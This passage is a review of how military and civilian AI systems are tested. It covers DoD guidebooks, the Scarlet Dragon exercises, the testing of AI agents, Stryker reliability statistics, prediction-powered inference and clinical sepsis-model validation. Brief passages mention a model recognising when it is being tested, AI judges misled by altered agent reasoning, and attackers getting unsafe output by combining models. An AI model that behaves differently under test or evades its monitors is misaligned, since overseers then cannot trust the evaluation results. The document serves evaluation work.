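Two guidebooks from 2025 add advice for developmental testers. DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends involving testers from the start of development, because developers refine machine-learning models continuously. It treats testing as a continuum from early research to fielded systems. Testers also help write testable requirements and work out how troops will use the system. In the drone programme, they might point out early that an analyst watching four screens cannot check every mark on each.

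DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers machines that act physically without continuous human control. Without an operator to catch errors, much of the responsibility for safety moves to designers, developers and testers. The guidebook's methods include runtime assurance, in which a simpler and more trusted mechanism monitors the system and takes over if the system is about to break a safety limit. Another method is task-based certification, under which a drone might be approved to follow a road in open country well before it is approved to fly through a town.

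The guidebook on AI-enabled systems leaves the testing of generative AI largely to future editions, and the guidebook on autonomous systems excludes decision aids that do not act physically. The general rules for test strategies still apply to a language model that drafts plans for a commander, but neither the manual nor the two guidebooks give testers a full method for testing it.

### Scarlet Dragon

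The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had been testing AI with the system's developers for several years before DoD wrote the manual. Its Scarlet Dragon exercises began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied how the corps used these exercises to develop its version of the Maven Smart System. She and her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise in June 2023.

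Maven collects images and other sensor data, uses image-recognition algorithms to help soldiers find possible targets, and sends strike requests up the chain of command. The exercises began with simple simulations and worked up to units firing live rounds at practice targets. Development ran in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises, so developers soon saw whether their changes worked. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the exercises were 90 to 120 days apart.

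At least 21 companies took part. Their engineers worked beside the soldiers, taught them to use the system and noted which features annoyed them. Sometimes the programme gave two companies the same task to see which approach worked better. It also hired another company, MORSE, to set up continuous testing.

This arrangement revealed problems that laboratory tests could easily have missed. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse when the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. In other cases, they switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. Developers would want to know about this, because even a tool with a high accuracy score doesn't help users who have switched it off.

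In the best-known result, the corps used about 20 people in its targeting cell to match the performance of an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff. Probasco reports that the corps had demonstrated this but does not publish the measurements. The comparison is also between an exercise and a war fought about two decades earlier. Direct access to satellite data and digital handling of requests probably saved much labour on their own, so the figure is good evidence for the whole system but cannot show how much the AI contributed.

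Scarlet Dragon is a strong example of integrated testing but a weak substitute for a dedicated operational test. The corps' commander judged the project by how efficiently it handled targets, a proper measure of operational effectiveness, instead of by software milestones. But the officer who led the development for artillery also helped to lead the exercises. *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* (St Clair, 2025) quotes a participant who liked that the exercise had no "defined timelines or deliverables". That freedom is useful for finding faults and trying ideas, but less useful for deciding whether to field a system, because without pass criteria nobody can say that the system has failed.

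The corps now holds the exercise three times a year and has added some controlled testing beforehand. Hocson (2026), in *XVIII Airborne Corps tests counter-UAS tech with industry partners*, describes how more than 50 companies gathered in August 2026 to prepare a joint defence against drones. Evaluators tested sensors one at a time against representative drones to see what each could detect and track, and which were ready for the September exercise. If the combined system did badly there, the individual results would help them work out whether the cause was a sensor or the connections between sensors.

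### Testing AI agents

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, chooses which tools to use and may remember earlier work. In June 2026 the Department of War, as the DoD now calls itself, launched Agent Network, a project that would use AI agents to search intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The department promised rigorous testing and operational evaluation.

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing methods could support promises like this one. They collected 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and found that the methods rely on eight assumptions about the system under test, all of which agents weaken.

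| What testers assume | Why an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort possible behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | The agent devises new actions, and similar-looking actions can have very different effects |
| They can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| The system connects to a fixed set of tools and platforms | The set can grow after approval |
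| Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory can carry over between trials |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change to the system | Memory can change the agent's behaviour without any new version |
| The objective stays the same | The agent changes its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents send each other free-form messages that nobody specified in advance |
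| A human supervisor can understand the system and step in in time | The agent is opaque, adapts, delegates work and may act too quickly |

The first assumption matters because testers can never try everything, so they group similar cases and test a few from each group. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes two reassignments of military units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main force an hour before that force attacks. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester might put them in one group and check only the harmless one.

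Long tasks make trials harder to repeat. Suppose an agent takes 30 steps and has a 2% chance of departing from its usual course at each one. If the steps were independent, about 45% of its runs (1 − 0.98³⁰) would contain at least one departure. In practice, an early departure changes what the agent sees afterwards, so the steps are not independent. Two headquarters could give the same agent the same problem and get different plans without either making a mistake. Testers therefore have to measure the spread of the results as well as their average.

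Testing the parts separately can miss faults that arise only when they are combined. Three agents might separately produce sound plans for supply, strike and reconnaissance that each assume a different timetable. Richard and colleagues also cite a non-military experiment on misuse, in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, but less than 3% of the time by attacking them separately.

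Human staff officers break most of these assumptions too. They remember things, reinterpret their orders and give different answers on different days. Armies still rely on them, but armies have centuries of experience with how officers fail, and one officer's mistake rarely occurs in every headquarters at once. Agents built on the same underlying model may all fail together for the same reason.

The evidence for the review's argument is mostly indirect. The difficulties it describes are inferred from how agents and test methods work, and no agents were tested. The review is based on public documents, supplemented by about a dozen interviews, so some of the problems may already have been solved in classified programmes. It still makes a convincing case that a programme's testers could follow every step of the existing process and know little about how their agent will behave in the field.

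### Narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods cannot support a broad claim about how a whole agent system will behave. They propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support if the methods mature.

Three of the claims concern what the agent may do. Testers would show that it works within a defined role and setting, that they can recognise a bad plan even when the final answer looks acceptable, and that the system checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before taking them. An agent that recommends supply routes in one region could meet these conditions more easily than one with a general instruction to support the commander.

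Another three concern change over time. Testers need to tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, trace the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified, and make sure that a correction reaches every place where the agent has stored or used the wrong information. The last is harder than deleting a file. If an agent has wrongly recorded that a bridge is intact, the error may already be in a summary, another agent's memory and the next day's convoy plan.

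The remaining four apply to groups of agents. Testers would have to show again, for the whole group, what they had shown for its members, and be able to observe the messages between agents. They would also have to trace a failure to its origin and detect capabilities or goals that appear only when the agents work together.

Many of the methods for supporting these claims are immature. For example, one way to find bad plans is to have another AI model act as a judge and read the record of what the agent did. In the first benchmark that compared such judges with experts, none performed well on every type of task. In another study, changing agents' written reasoning but not their actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. The review recommends using AI judges to explore results and decide what people should look at first, but not to certify a system.

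None of the ten claims covers whether a human supervisor can control the agent. The review left this out because it requires studies of people at work. An operational test with ordinary officers is a good way to get this evidence, for example by recording how often they reject a bad recommendation and how long they have to do so. A high approval rate alone could mean either that the agent is usually right or that the officers have stopped checking.

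### Why test results may need an expiry date

Test organisations usually treat a result as valid until someone changes the system. They freeze the approved version, control updates and retest after certain changes. This approach works poorly for an agent with a lasting memory.

An agent might track ships and pass its picture of the sea from one watch officer to the next, mixing its own guesses with the sensor data. After a month, these guesses would affect which ships it looks for and what it tells the officer. The software would still have the same version number as on the day of the test, so nothing would prompt a retest. Freezing the agent's memory would preserve the tested system but also remove the feature that made it useful.

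Richard and colleagues therefore propose that evidence about agents should expire under defined conditions, and that someone should be responsible for the uncertainty that remains. The condition could be a date, a new tool or a measured change in behaviour. A date is simple but arbitrary, because one agent may change in a week while another hardly changes in a year. A measured change is more relevant, but testers have to look for it continually.

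One method is to keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, including its original memory, and give it a sample of the fielded agent's missions. In a hypothetical example, two runs of the frozen copy reach different recommendations on 12% of missions by chance. If the fielded agent differs from the copy on 14%, there is little sign of change. If it differs on 35%, its old test results probably no longer describe it. Testers would then need to find out which of the two is better, because the comparison cannot show this and the fielded agent may have learned something useful.

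Nobody yet knows how large a change should invalidate a test result, which the review names as a main unsolved problem. DoD's AI manual already requires programme managers to choose criteria for retesting after fielding, so a rule for when agents' test results expire would extend an existing duty. Aviation and nuclear power offer precedents for renewing approval during service, and US regulators let medical device makers get advance approval for a limited range of changes.

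If approval has to be renewed anyway, a programme can also grant it in stages. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) recommends starting with controlled developer tests and moving to operational tests only if the model does well enough. Operational tests would begin with low-stakes work such as document automation, using unclassified information and few permissions, and gradually move to higher-stakes work. Any worrying behaviour would be reported to the developmental testers, who could rerun the situation thousands of times in simulation to see what the agent might have done next.

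This order limits the harm from faults that the controlled tests missed, and each stage produces data that the developer could not have generated alone. But Pistillo and Stix do not report a trial of it, and success at one stage is limited evidence about the next. An agent that has formatted thousands of reports without trouble has not shown that it can direct a convoy correctly. When it gains permission to direct convoys, testers should go back to controlled tests of the new task before they try it with a real unit.

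## Estimating field performance from both kinds of data

Developer tests and operational tests of the same system rarely give matching results. The developer's data set is usually large, because controlled tests are cheap to repeat, but it is biased because the test conditions differ from those in the field. More testing under the same conditions would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Operational data come from real use, but there are usually so few that a few lucky or unlucky days can change the average a great deal. Statisticians have tried to combine the two sets into an estimate that is both relevant to field use and fairly precise.

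### The Stryker tests of 2003

The Stryker is a family of wheeled armoured vehicles that share a chassis. The US Army required an average of at least 1,000 miles between system aborts, which are failures that prevent a vehicle from starting its mission or force it out of service immediately. *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, by Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues, reports the results of two tests from 2003.

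| Test | Miles driven | Mission-ending failures | Miles per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 192,793 | 131 | 1,472 |
| Operational | 66,749 | 68 | 982 |
| Both, added together | 259,542 | 199 | 1,304 |

The operational test lasted only two weeks and used typical crews. Its roads, mission lengths and mix of vehicles also differed from the developer's. The vehicle mix explains little of the difference in results, because weighting the developer's failure rates by the miles each type drove in the operational test lowers the developer's figure only from 1,472 to about 1,410.

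Adding the tests together gives 1,304 miles, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of about 1,135 to 1,506 miles. An official who saw only these figures would have had no reason to suspect a shortfall. The pooled estimate also depends on how much developer testing the Army did. Another 200,000 developer miles at the same failure rate would have raised it to about 1,370 without any change to the vehicles.

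The operational data alone give an interval of 774 to 1,264 miles, so the family's narrow miss could have been bad luck. There was much less doubt about the engineer vehicle, which clears mines and obstacles. It failed 13 times in 3,771 miles, or once every 290 miles on average, and the top of its interval was only 545 miles.

The commander's vehicle had the opposite problem. It failed only once in 8,494 miles, which gives an average of 8,494 miles between failures and an interval from 1,525 to 335,495 miles. Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman call the estimate "highly suspect" in *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*. None of the six commander's vehicles drove more than 2,000 miles in the operational test, and the type had averaged less than 2,200 miles between failures in the developer test. The Army made no major changes between the two tests that could explain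 such an improvement.

### One shift for the whole family

Dickinson and colleagues' first solution was a regression, an equation that estimates the effect of several factors at once. In simplified form, it is:

log(η) = baseline + 0.267 × phase + vehicle effect

Here η is a typical distance to failure, and "phase" is 1 for the developer test and 0 for the operational test. Because the equation adds effects on a logarithmic scale, the phase effect multiplies the distance by the same factor for every vehicle. The estimated factor is e^−0.267, or 0.77, a loss of 23% between one test and the other. With a standard error of 0.207, the true factor could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.51 to 1.15.

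This approach uses the developer's data without treating them as field data. The developer test shows how the commander's vehicle compares with other Stryker variants, and data from those variants show how much reliability Strykers lose under operational conditions. Combining the two gives an operational estimate of 2,861 miles for the commander's vehicle.

Their second solution was a Bayesian hierarchical model. A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, called a prior, and updates it with the data. In this model, each type of Stryker has its own typical distance, η, in the developer test. Its typical distance in the operational test is δ × η, with the same δ for every type. The model is hierarchical because it treats the values of η as draws from one distribution for the whole family. The estimate for a type with little data therefore moves towards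 the family's average, while the estimate for a type with many failures depends mostly on that type's own data.

The estimate of δ was 0.83, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.26, and the estimated probability that Strykers were less reliable in the operational test was 83%. The model could also estimate reliability for the medical evacuation vehicle, which had no developer test and did not fail in its 1,967 operational miles. The table gives average miles between failures, with 95% intervals in brackets.

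| Vehicle | Operational failures | Operational data alone | Regression | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry carrier | 35 | 857 (616–1,230) | 1,149 (704–1,595) | 1,302 (864–1,960) |
| Engineer | 13 | 290 (170–545) | 479 (241–717) | 608 (344–1,043) |
| Commander's | 1 | 8,494 (1,525–335,495) | 2,861 (556–5,166) | 2,664 (1,291–5,346) |
| Medical evacuation | 0 | At least 657 | No estimate | 2,529 (751–7,245) |

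Both models clearly improve the estimate for the commander's vehicle. The estimate for the medical vehicle comes mostly from assuming that the vehicle resembles the other Strykers, so its interval is wide.

The infantry carrier's result is more troubling. Its nearly 30,000 operational miles were enough to estimate its reliability with little other data, yet the hierarchical model raised the estimate from 857 to 1,302 miles, from below the requirement to above it. The interval also became wider. Some of the rise probably comes from a different assumption about failures. The traditional analysis uses an exponential distribution, in which a vehicle is equally likely to fail in every mile. Both models use a Weibull distribution, which lets the risk change with distance, and in both the estimated risk falls the further a vehicle has gone since its last failure. That implies some very long runs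 without a failure, which raise the average, although few vehicles could have driven that far in a two-week test.

The shared shift is also open to doubt. If each type had kept its developer failure rate, the infantry, engineer and antitank vehicles would have failed about 30 times in the operational test, but they failed 60 times. The four other types that went through both tests would have failed about 16 times, but they failed only 8 times. A shared shift would have changed the number of failures in both groups by the same factor.

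Eight failures are too few to rule out chance, especially when the grouping was based on the results. A formal test would not settle the matter either. The National Academies' *Combining Information in Practice*, written for the Stryker evaluation, warns that tests of whether small datasets are alike seldom detect a difference unless it is large.

### A hard research problem

In 2015 the National Research Council encouraged attempts to combine developer and operational data but described them as "difficult research problems for which only a few individual cases have been explored". The two tests usually differ in users and conditions, and they may also use different rules for counting failures. Engineers also change the design between tests, so the two datasets may describe different versions of the system.

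The panel thought that the only way to find out whether such models work was to compare their estimates with reliability in the field. Dickinson and colleagues' case study does not include that comparison. It shows that their estimates are more plausible than the traditional ones for the vehicles with very little data, although they describe the estimates as more accurate. The panel also wanted reports to separate "demonstrated results" from "inferred estimates". The Stryker family's 982 miles is a demonstrated result, and the 2,664 miles for the commander's vehicle is an inferred estimate.

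Later Bayesian work has mostly examined how much the estimates depend on the assumptions. *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) describes two alternatives to the hierarchical model. The first gives the developer's data a fixed, reduced weight chosen by the analyst. The second, called a normalized power prior, estimates the weight from the data, which takes far more computation but relies less on the analyst's judgement.

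A reduced weight does not remove bias. Suppose the failure rate is constant and each developer mile and failure counts for a fraction *a* of an operational one. The Stryker family's average is then:

(66,749 + *a* × 192,793) ÷ (68 + *a* × 131)

With a weight of 10%, the estimate is 1,061 miles. Any weight above about 2% raises the estimate above the requirement. The developer's data cover so many miles that including even a small share of them can reverse the conclusion. A model with a shift is at least meant to correct the bias, but estimating the shift requires enough operational data.

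*A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation* (Krometis, Provost and colleagues, 2025) applies several of these methods to the Stryker data and measures the influence of each assumption. It concludes that the methods are promising but that defensible results depend on careful, justifiable assumptions. Assumptions differed even between the two Stryker analyses, since Dickinson and colleagues allowed for the possibility that vehicles do better in the operational test, while Fronczyk and colleagues used a prior that rules it out.

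The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) accepts Bayesian analysis under certain conditions. Its *Bayesian Methods* tells testers to weight earlier data by relevance and check how much the result depends on the prior. It also forbids priors so strong that operational data can hardly change the result. Testers must describe the analysis in the test plan in advance, which makes it harder for them to choose whichever weight produces a pass.

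Results from past programmes could supply a better prior for the shift. Dickinson and colleagues report that vehicles typically lose 20% to 50% of their reliability in operational tests. If testers knew how large the loss had been for dozens of similar vehicles, they could start from that range and narrow it with their own data. This works only if someone kept the old results in a usable form. The National Academies found that organisations seldom do, because the money they spend on an archive mostly benefits later programmes.

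### What a shared shift would mean for AI

For AI, the equivalent assumption is that the gap between benchmark performance and performance in real use stays about the same from one model to the next. This gap is easier to express in odds, the number of successes per failure, because a fixed gap in percentage points can give impossible results when success rates are near 0% or 100%.

In an invented example, the first version of a benefits chatbot answered 80% of benchmark questions correctly (odds of 4 to 1) and 67% of real users' questions (2 to 1). The second version got 90% on the benchmark (9 to 1) and 82% in use (4.5 to 1). Both times, the odds in use were half the benchmark odds. If a third version scores 95% on the benchmark, its odds are 19 to 1, and halving them gives a forecast of about 90% in use.

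Two earlier versions are very weak evidence that the multiplier is stable. If it had been 0.3 for one version and 0.9 for the other, the same benchmark score would be compatible with anything from 85% to 94% in use. A hierarchical model could estimate how much the multiplier varies, but only if the developer had evaluated many versions with both kinds of testing.

Sometimes there is a specific reason to expect the shift to change. The developer may have trained the third version on questions very similar to the benchmark's, which would raise its score without helping claimants much. The third version may also be better at recognising when it is being tested, or the benefits office may have changed the screen through which people use it.

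The gap between test and field performance can differ from user to user, even for the same model. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), 800 real users of ChatGPT and Gemini asked the chatbots benchmark questions and other set questions through their own accounts. The answers consistently varied more than when researchers asked the models the questions without any user history, because the products adapt to each user. An average shift might still predict the average result, but it would hide a group of users for whom the product works badly.

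One response is to adjust existing benchmarks so that they better predict which model people will prefer in use. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) does this using comparisons between models, and the adjusted benchmarks also worked for larger models that were not used in the adjustment. A correct ranking can help a buyer choose between two chatbots, but not estimate how often either will succeed.

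Some measures need less correction than others. The National Academies observed that if a Stryker vehicle fits into a C-130 transport aircraft in one test, that result is valid for all tests, but that its effectiveness in combat depends on the situation. A chatbot developer's measurements of whether a file format opens correctly probably also apply at the benefits office, but its measurements of whether people understand the advice probably do not.

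Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* that testers of military AI should record how realistic each test was and work out how the tests relate before combining them. In their illustration, software that finds targets in drone video makes most of its errors near the edges of the picture. The developer could share a map of those errors without releasing its proprietary data, and testers would then know to check how often targets appear at the edges in real missions. But the paper is a proposal, and the computational methods for combining the evidence still need to be adapted for AI.

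### Correcting automatic scores on real sessions

Once a system is in use, its owner can avoid assuming a stable shift. Real sessions are then plentiful, but reliable information about how they turned out is scarce. A common shortcut is to have another language model judge each session, but such judges make systematic errors. In prediction-powered inference, the model judges every session, people judge a random sample, and the model's average is corrected by the error found in that sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for sciences in which a model's predictions are easy to get and good measurements are hard to get.

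Suppose the benefits chatbot handles 20,400 sessions in a month. The office chooses 400 at random, and clerks follow up each case to find out whether the claimant's problem was solved. An AI judge reads the transcripts of all 20,400. In the sample, the clerks' findings and the judge's ratings compare as follows.

| | Clerk: solved | Clerk: not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: solved | 284 | 52 |
| Judge: not solved | 12 | 52 |

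The judge marked 336 of these sessions as solved, or 84%, but the clerks found that only 296 were, or 74%. The judge therefore overestimated success by 10 percentage points. Among the other 20,000 sessions, it marked 82% as solved. The corrected estimate is:

82% + (74% − 84%) = 72%

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(variance of the corrections ÷ 400 + variance of the judge's marks ÷ 20,000), which comes to 3.8 points. The clerks' 400 results alone would have given an estimate of 74%, with a margin of 4.3 points. The gain is modest because the judge's marks differed from the clerks' results in 16% of sessions. If they had differed in only 5%, the margin could have fallen to about 2.2 points, and the office would have needed nearly 1,500 checks by clerks to match that without the judge.

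A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human checks alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with a number, λ, that sets how heavily the calculation relies on the judge. If λ is 0, only the human results count, and if it is 1, the calculation is the one above. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the automatic scores are biased. In the benefits example, the best λ is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 72.7% and reduces the margin to about 3.6 points.

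An older correction starts from the judge's error rates. The judge recognised 96% of the solved cases but only 50% of the unsolved ones. From these rates, the office can calculate that a true success rate of about 70% would lead the judge to mark 82% of cases as solved. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and worked out when prediction-powered estimates are more precise.

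For the method to work, both samples must come from the same kind of use. Suppose the office had used human marks from the developer's benchmark instead of relying on the clerks. The benchmark's questions are clear, and the judge overestimates success on them by only 2 points. The corrected figure would have been 80% instead of 72%, and its narrow margin of error would have made it look trustworthy. The method corrects the judge's errors only on the kind of session that people checked, so somebody has to check real sessions.

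Reweighting can correct some differences between the samples, such as too many simple questions among those the clerks checked. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) found that existing versions of the method had no general way to handle such differences and proposed estimators that can handle them.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes two further mistakes. The first is to build the judge with the same human results that later correct it. This makes the judge's errors look smaller than they are and the margin of error too narrow, as Song and colleagues showed with house prices predicted from satellite images. A developer that adjusts the judge's instructions until it agrees with the 400 clerks' results makes the same mistake. The developer then needs a fresh sample to correct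 the judge, much as defence testers need data that the developer has not seen.

The other problem is missing outcomes. If clerks can reach only 300 of the 400 claimants, and people whose claims failed are less likely to answer, the estimated success rate will be too high. The bias is in the human results, so it remains whether or not the office also uses the judge. The office would do better to spend its money on finding the missing claimants than on enlarging the sample.

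*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the idea beyond simulations, to systems that rank documents. It checks the method on a public benchmark and in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a live product.

### How many sessions a rare harm needs

An average success rate of 72% is fairly easy to estimate from 400 sessions. But a harm that occurs once in a thousand sessions may not appear in them, and its absence is weak evidence that it is rare.

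If the harm has probability *p* in each session and sessions are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is approximately 3 ÷ *n*. For 300 sessions it is 0.99%, so a clean record of 300 rules out only rates above about 1%. To rule out a rate of 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 sessions without an event, and for 0.01% about 30,000. The medical evacuation Stryker's minimum of 657 miles comes from the same calculation, 1,967 miles divided by about 3.

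A safe system can easily fail such a test. In an example from the National Academies, vehicles must average 10,000 miles between failures, and the test requires three of them to drive 10,000 miles each without failing. A design that averaged 15,000 miles would pass only 13.5% of the time, and one that averaged 30,000 only 37%. Likewise, a chatbot with a true harm rate of 0.5% meets a limit of 1% but has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 sessions without an event. A test of this kind should therefore use more sessions and allow a few events.

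Sessions are often not independent. Suppose the 300 sessions came from 30 people who each used the chatbot ten times. If whatever triggers the harm is a fixed feature of the person, such as a rare medical condition, the test has covered only 30 independent cases, and the upper bound is 9.5%. Usually one person's sessions are only partly correlated. A standard approximation divides the number of sessions by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of sessions per person and ρ is the correlation between sessions from the same person. With ten sessions each and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 sessions count as about 107 independent ones, and the bound is about 2.8%.

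Shared conditions can affect everyone in the same way. If all 300 sessions took place in a quiet week before a change in the benefits rules, they provide little evidence about performance in the week after the change. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied this problem for a safety system in a nuclear power plant. They found that assuming independence can make assessments "extremely optimistic", because software with a high failure rate may still be very likely to get through a long test without failing. Their alternative includes the assessor's doubts about independence in the calculation and gives a more cautious bound.

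Undetected harms weaken the claim further. If reviewers notice only half of them, a clean record of 300 sessions gives an upper bound of about 2%. Automatic screening covers many more sessions, but it can miss harms too. Suppose a judge screens 20,000 sessions and flags 100, and people confirm that 40 of these were harmful, or 0.2% of all sessions. If people also check 300 of the 19,900 unflagged sessions and find no harm, up to 1% of the unflagged sessions could still be harmful, which would add nearly 200 cases. The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1.2%, and the best way to reduce that uncertainty is to check more of the unflagged sessions.

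A model update can make most of a clean record irrelevant. Suppose the developer replaced the model after 200 of the 300 sessions. The new version has only 100 clean sessions, which give an upper bound of about 3% on its harm rate. The tester can keep the 1% claim only with good evidence that the update did not raise the harm rate. Counting each old session as half a session would give a bound of 1.5%, but the tester would need to justify that weight, as with the weights in the Stryker analysis. Sessions with the old version could not have revealed a fault that the update introduced.

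## Clinical AI: from accuracy on records to trials in care

Medical researchers now test clinical AI in stages similar to those they have long used for drugs. A tool that reads scans or warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, usually starts on old patient records, where its mistakes cannot hurt anyone. Later stages move it closer to ordinary care, and each can reveal failures that the previous one could not.

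| Stage | What researchers do | Failure it can reveal for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | Run the model on patients whose outcomes they already know | The model cannot tell who has the disease |
| Other sites | Repeat the test on records from hospitals that supplied no training data | The model depends on one hospital's patients, equipment or record-keeping |
| Silent trial | Run the model on live data but hide its output | Data arrive late or incomplete, or the model would raise too many alerts |
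| Small live study | Show the output to a few clinicians and watch them work | Staff misread or ignore the output, or it slows the clinic down |
| Randomised trial | Decide by chance which clinicians or patients get the tool, then compare results | Decisions change but patients do no better |
| Monitoring | Keep measuring after adoption | Results get worse as patients, software or habits change |

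Many tools are still early in this sequence. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) examined how 20 studies had evaluated AI tools for emergency departments. Eight tested the tool live or on newly arriving patients, and seven used only past records.

### Past records and other hospitals

Past records are cheap and plentiful, but they also reflect the care that patients received. Doctors order more tests for people who look ill, so a model can score well by using test orders as a sign that a doctor was worried. Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani (2026), in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, warn that such a model may be detecting the process of care and not the disease.

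They also give examples of models whose scores fell at new sites. The scores are AUROCs, which here measure how well a model ranks patients with the disease above those without it. A model for coronary artery disease scored 0.89 on its developers' data and 0.83 on outside data. A model for liver fibrosis scored 0.82 on its developers' data, and 0.75 and 0.79 in two outside groups.

The sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, had a larger gap. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital, excluding any score that came after a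 clinician had intervened.

Wong and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis prediction model. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). The model raised an alert for nearly a fifth of all patients, though only 7% developed sepsis. Wong told MedCity News (2021) that it had "minimal benefit above usual clinical practice".

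Part of the gap arose because Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical signs. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes were an imprecise measure of what matters to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so an alert based on that order gives the doctor little new information.

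A larger set of records from the same hospitals, labelled with the same billing codes, would have had the same weaknesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites results from tests at other hospitals that range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital could not safely assume that either Epic's figure or Michigan's would apply to its own patients.

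### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, the model works with data as they arrive. An old record may show a blood result from 9 a.m. that did not reach the hospital's computer until 11, and testing the model on that record would let it use the result two hours too early. A silent trial also lets the hospital count the alerts its nurses would have received, before any nurse has to answer one.

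Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital could train further on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems. The new version sent the alerts while the old one ran silently on the same patients, so the researchers could compare the two versions directly.

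The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so most of the gap between its figures and the hospitals' had disappeared.

The model gave staff many false alarms despite its good AUROCs. Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The site with the best AUROC did not have the highest share of correct alerts, because sepsis was rarer there.

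| Per 1,000 patients (approximate) | MetroHealth, Cleveland | Oregon Health & Science University |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Patients with sepsis | 18 | 64 |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 11 | 38 |
| False alarms | 39 | 112 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | About 20% | About 26% |

The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold might miss most of its cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

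Two features of the study probably make the new version look better than it is. First, the study followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Second, the new version's alerts were live, while the old version ran silently. The study counted a case as sepsis only if a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. The new version's alerts could therefore have helped create the cases they appeared to predict. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

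The comparison cannot show whether the alerts helped patients. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Watching people use it

Silent trials leave out what staff do with the output. Google's system for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can cause blindness, shows how much this can matter. Google had tested the system on 25,326 retinal photographs from diabetic patients across Thailand, all clear enough to judge ("gradable").

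Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, then observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics during regular visits over eight months. Lighting differed between clinics, and some photographs came out blurred or partly dark. The system rejected many of these as ungradable, including some that a clinician might have accepted. TechRecipe, a technology news site, reported that more than a fifth of the photographs could not be assessed and that slow internet connections delayed uploads.

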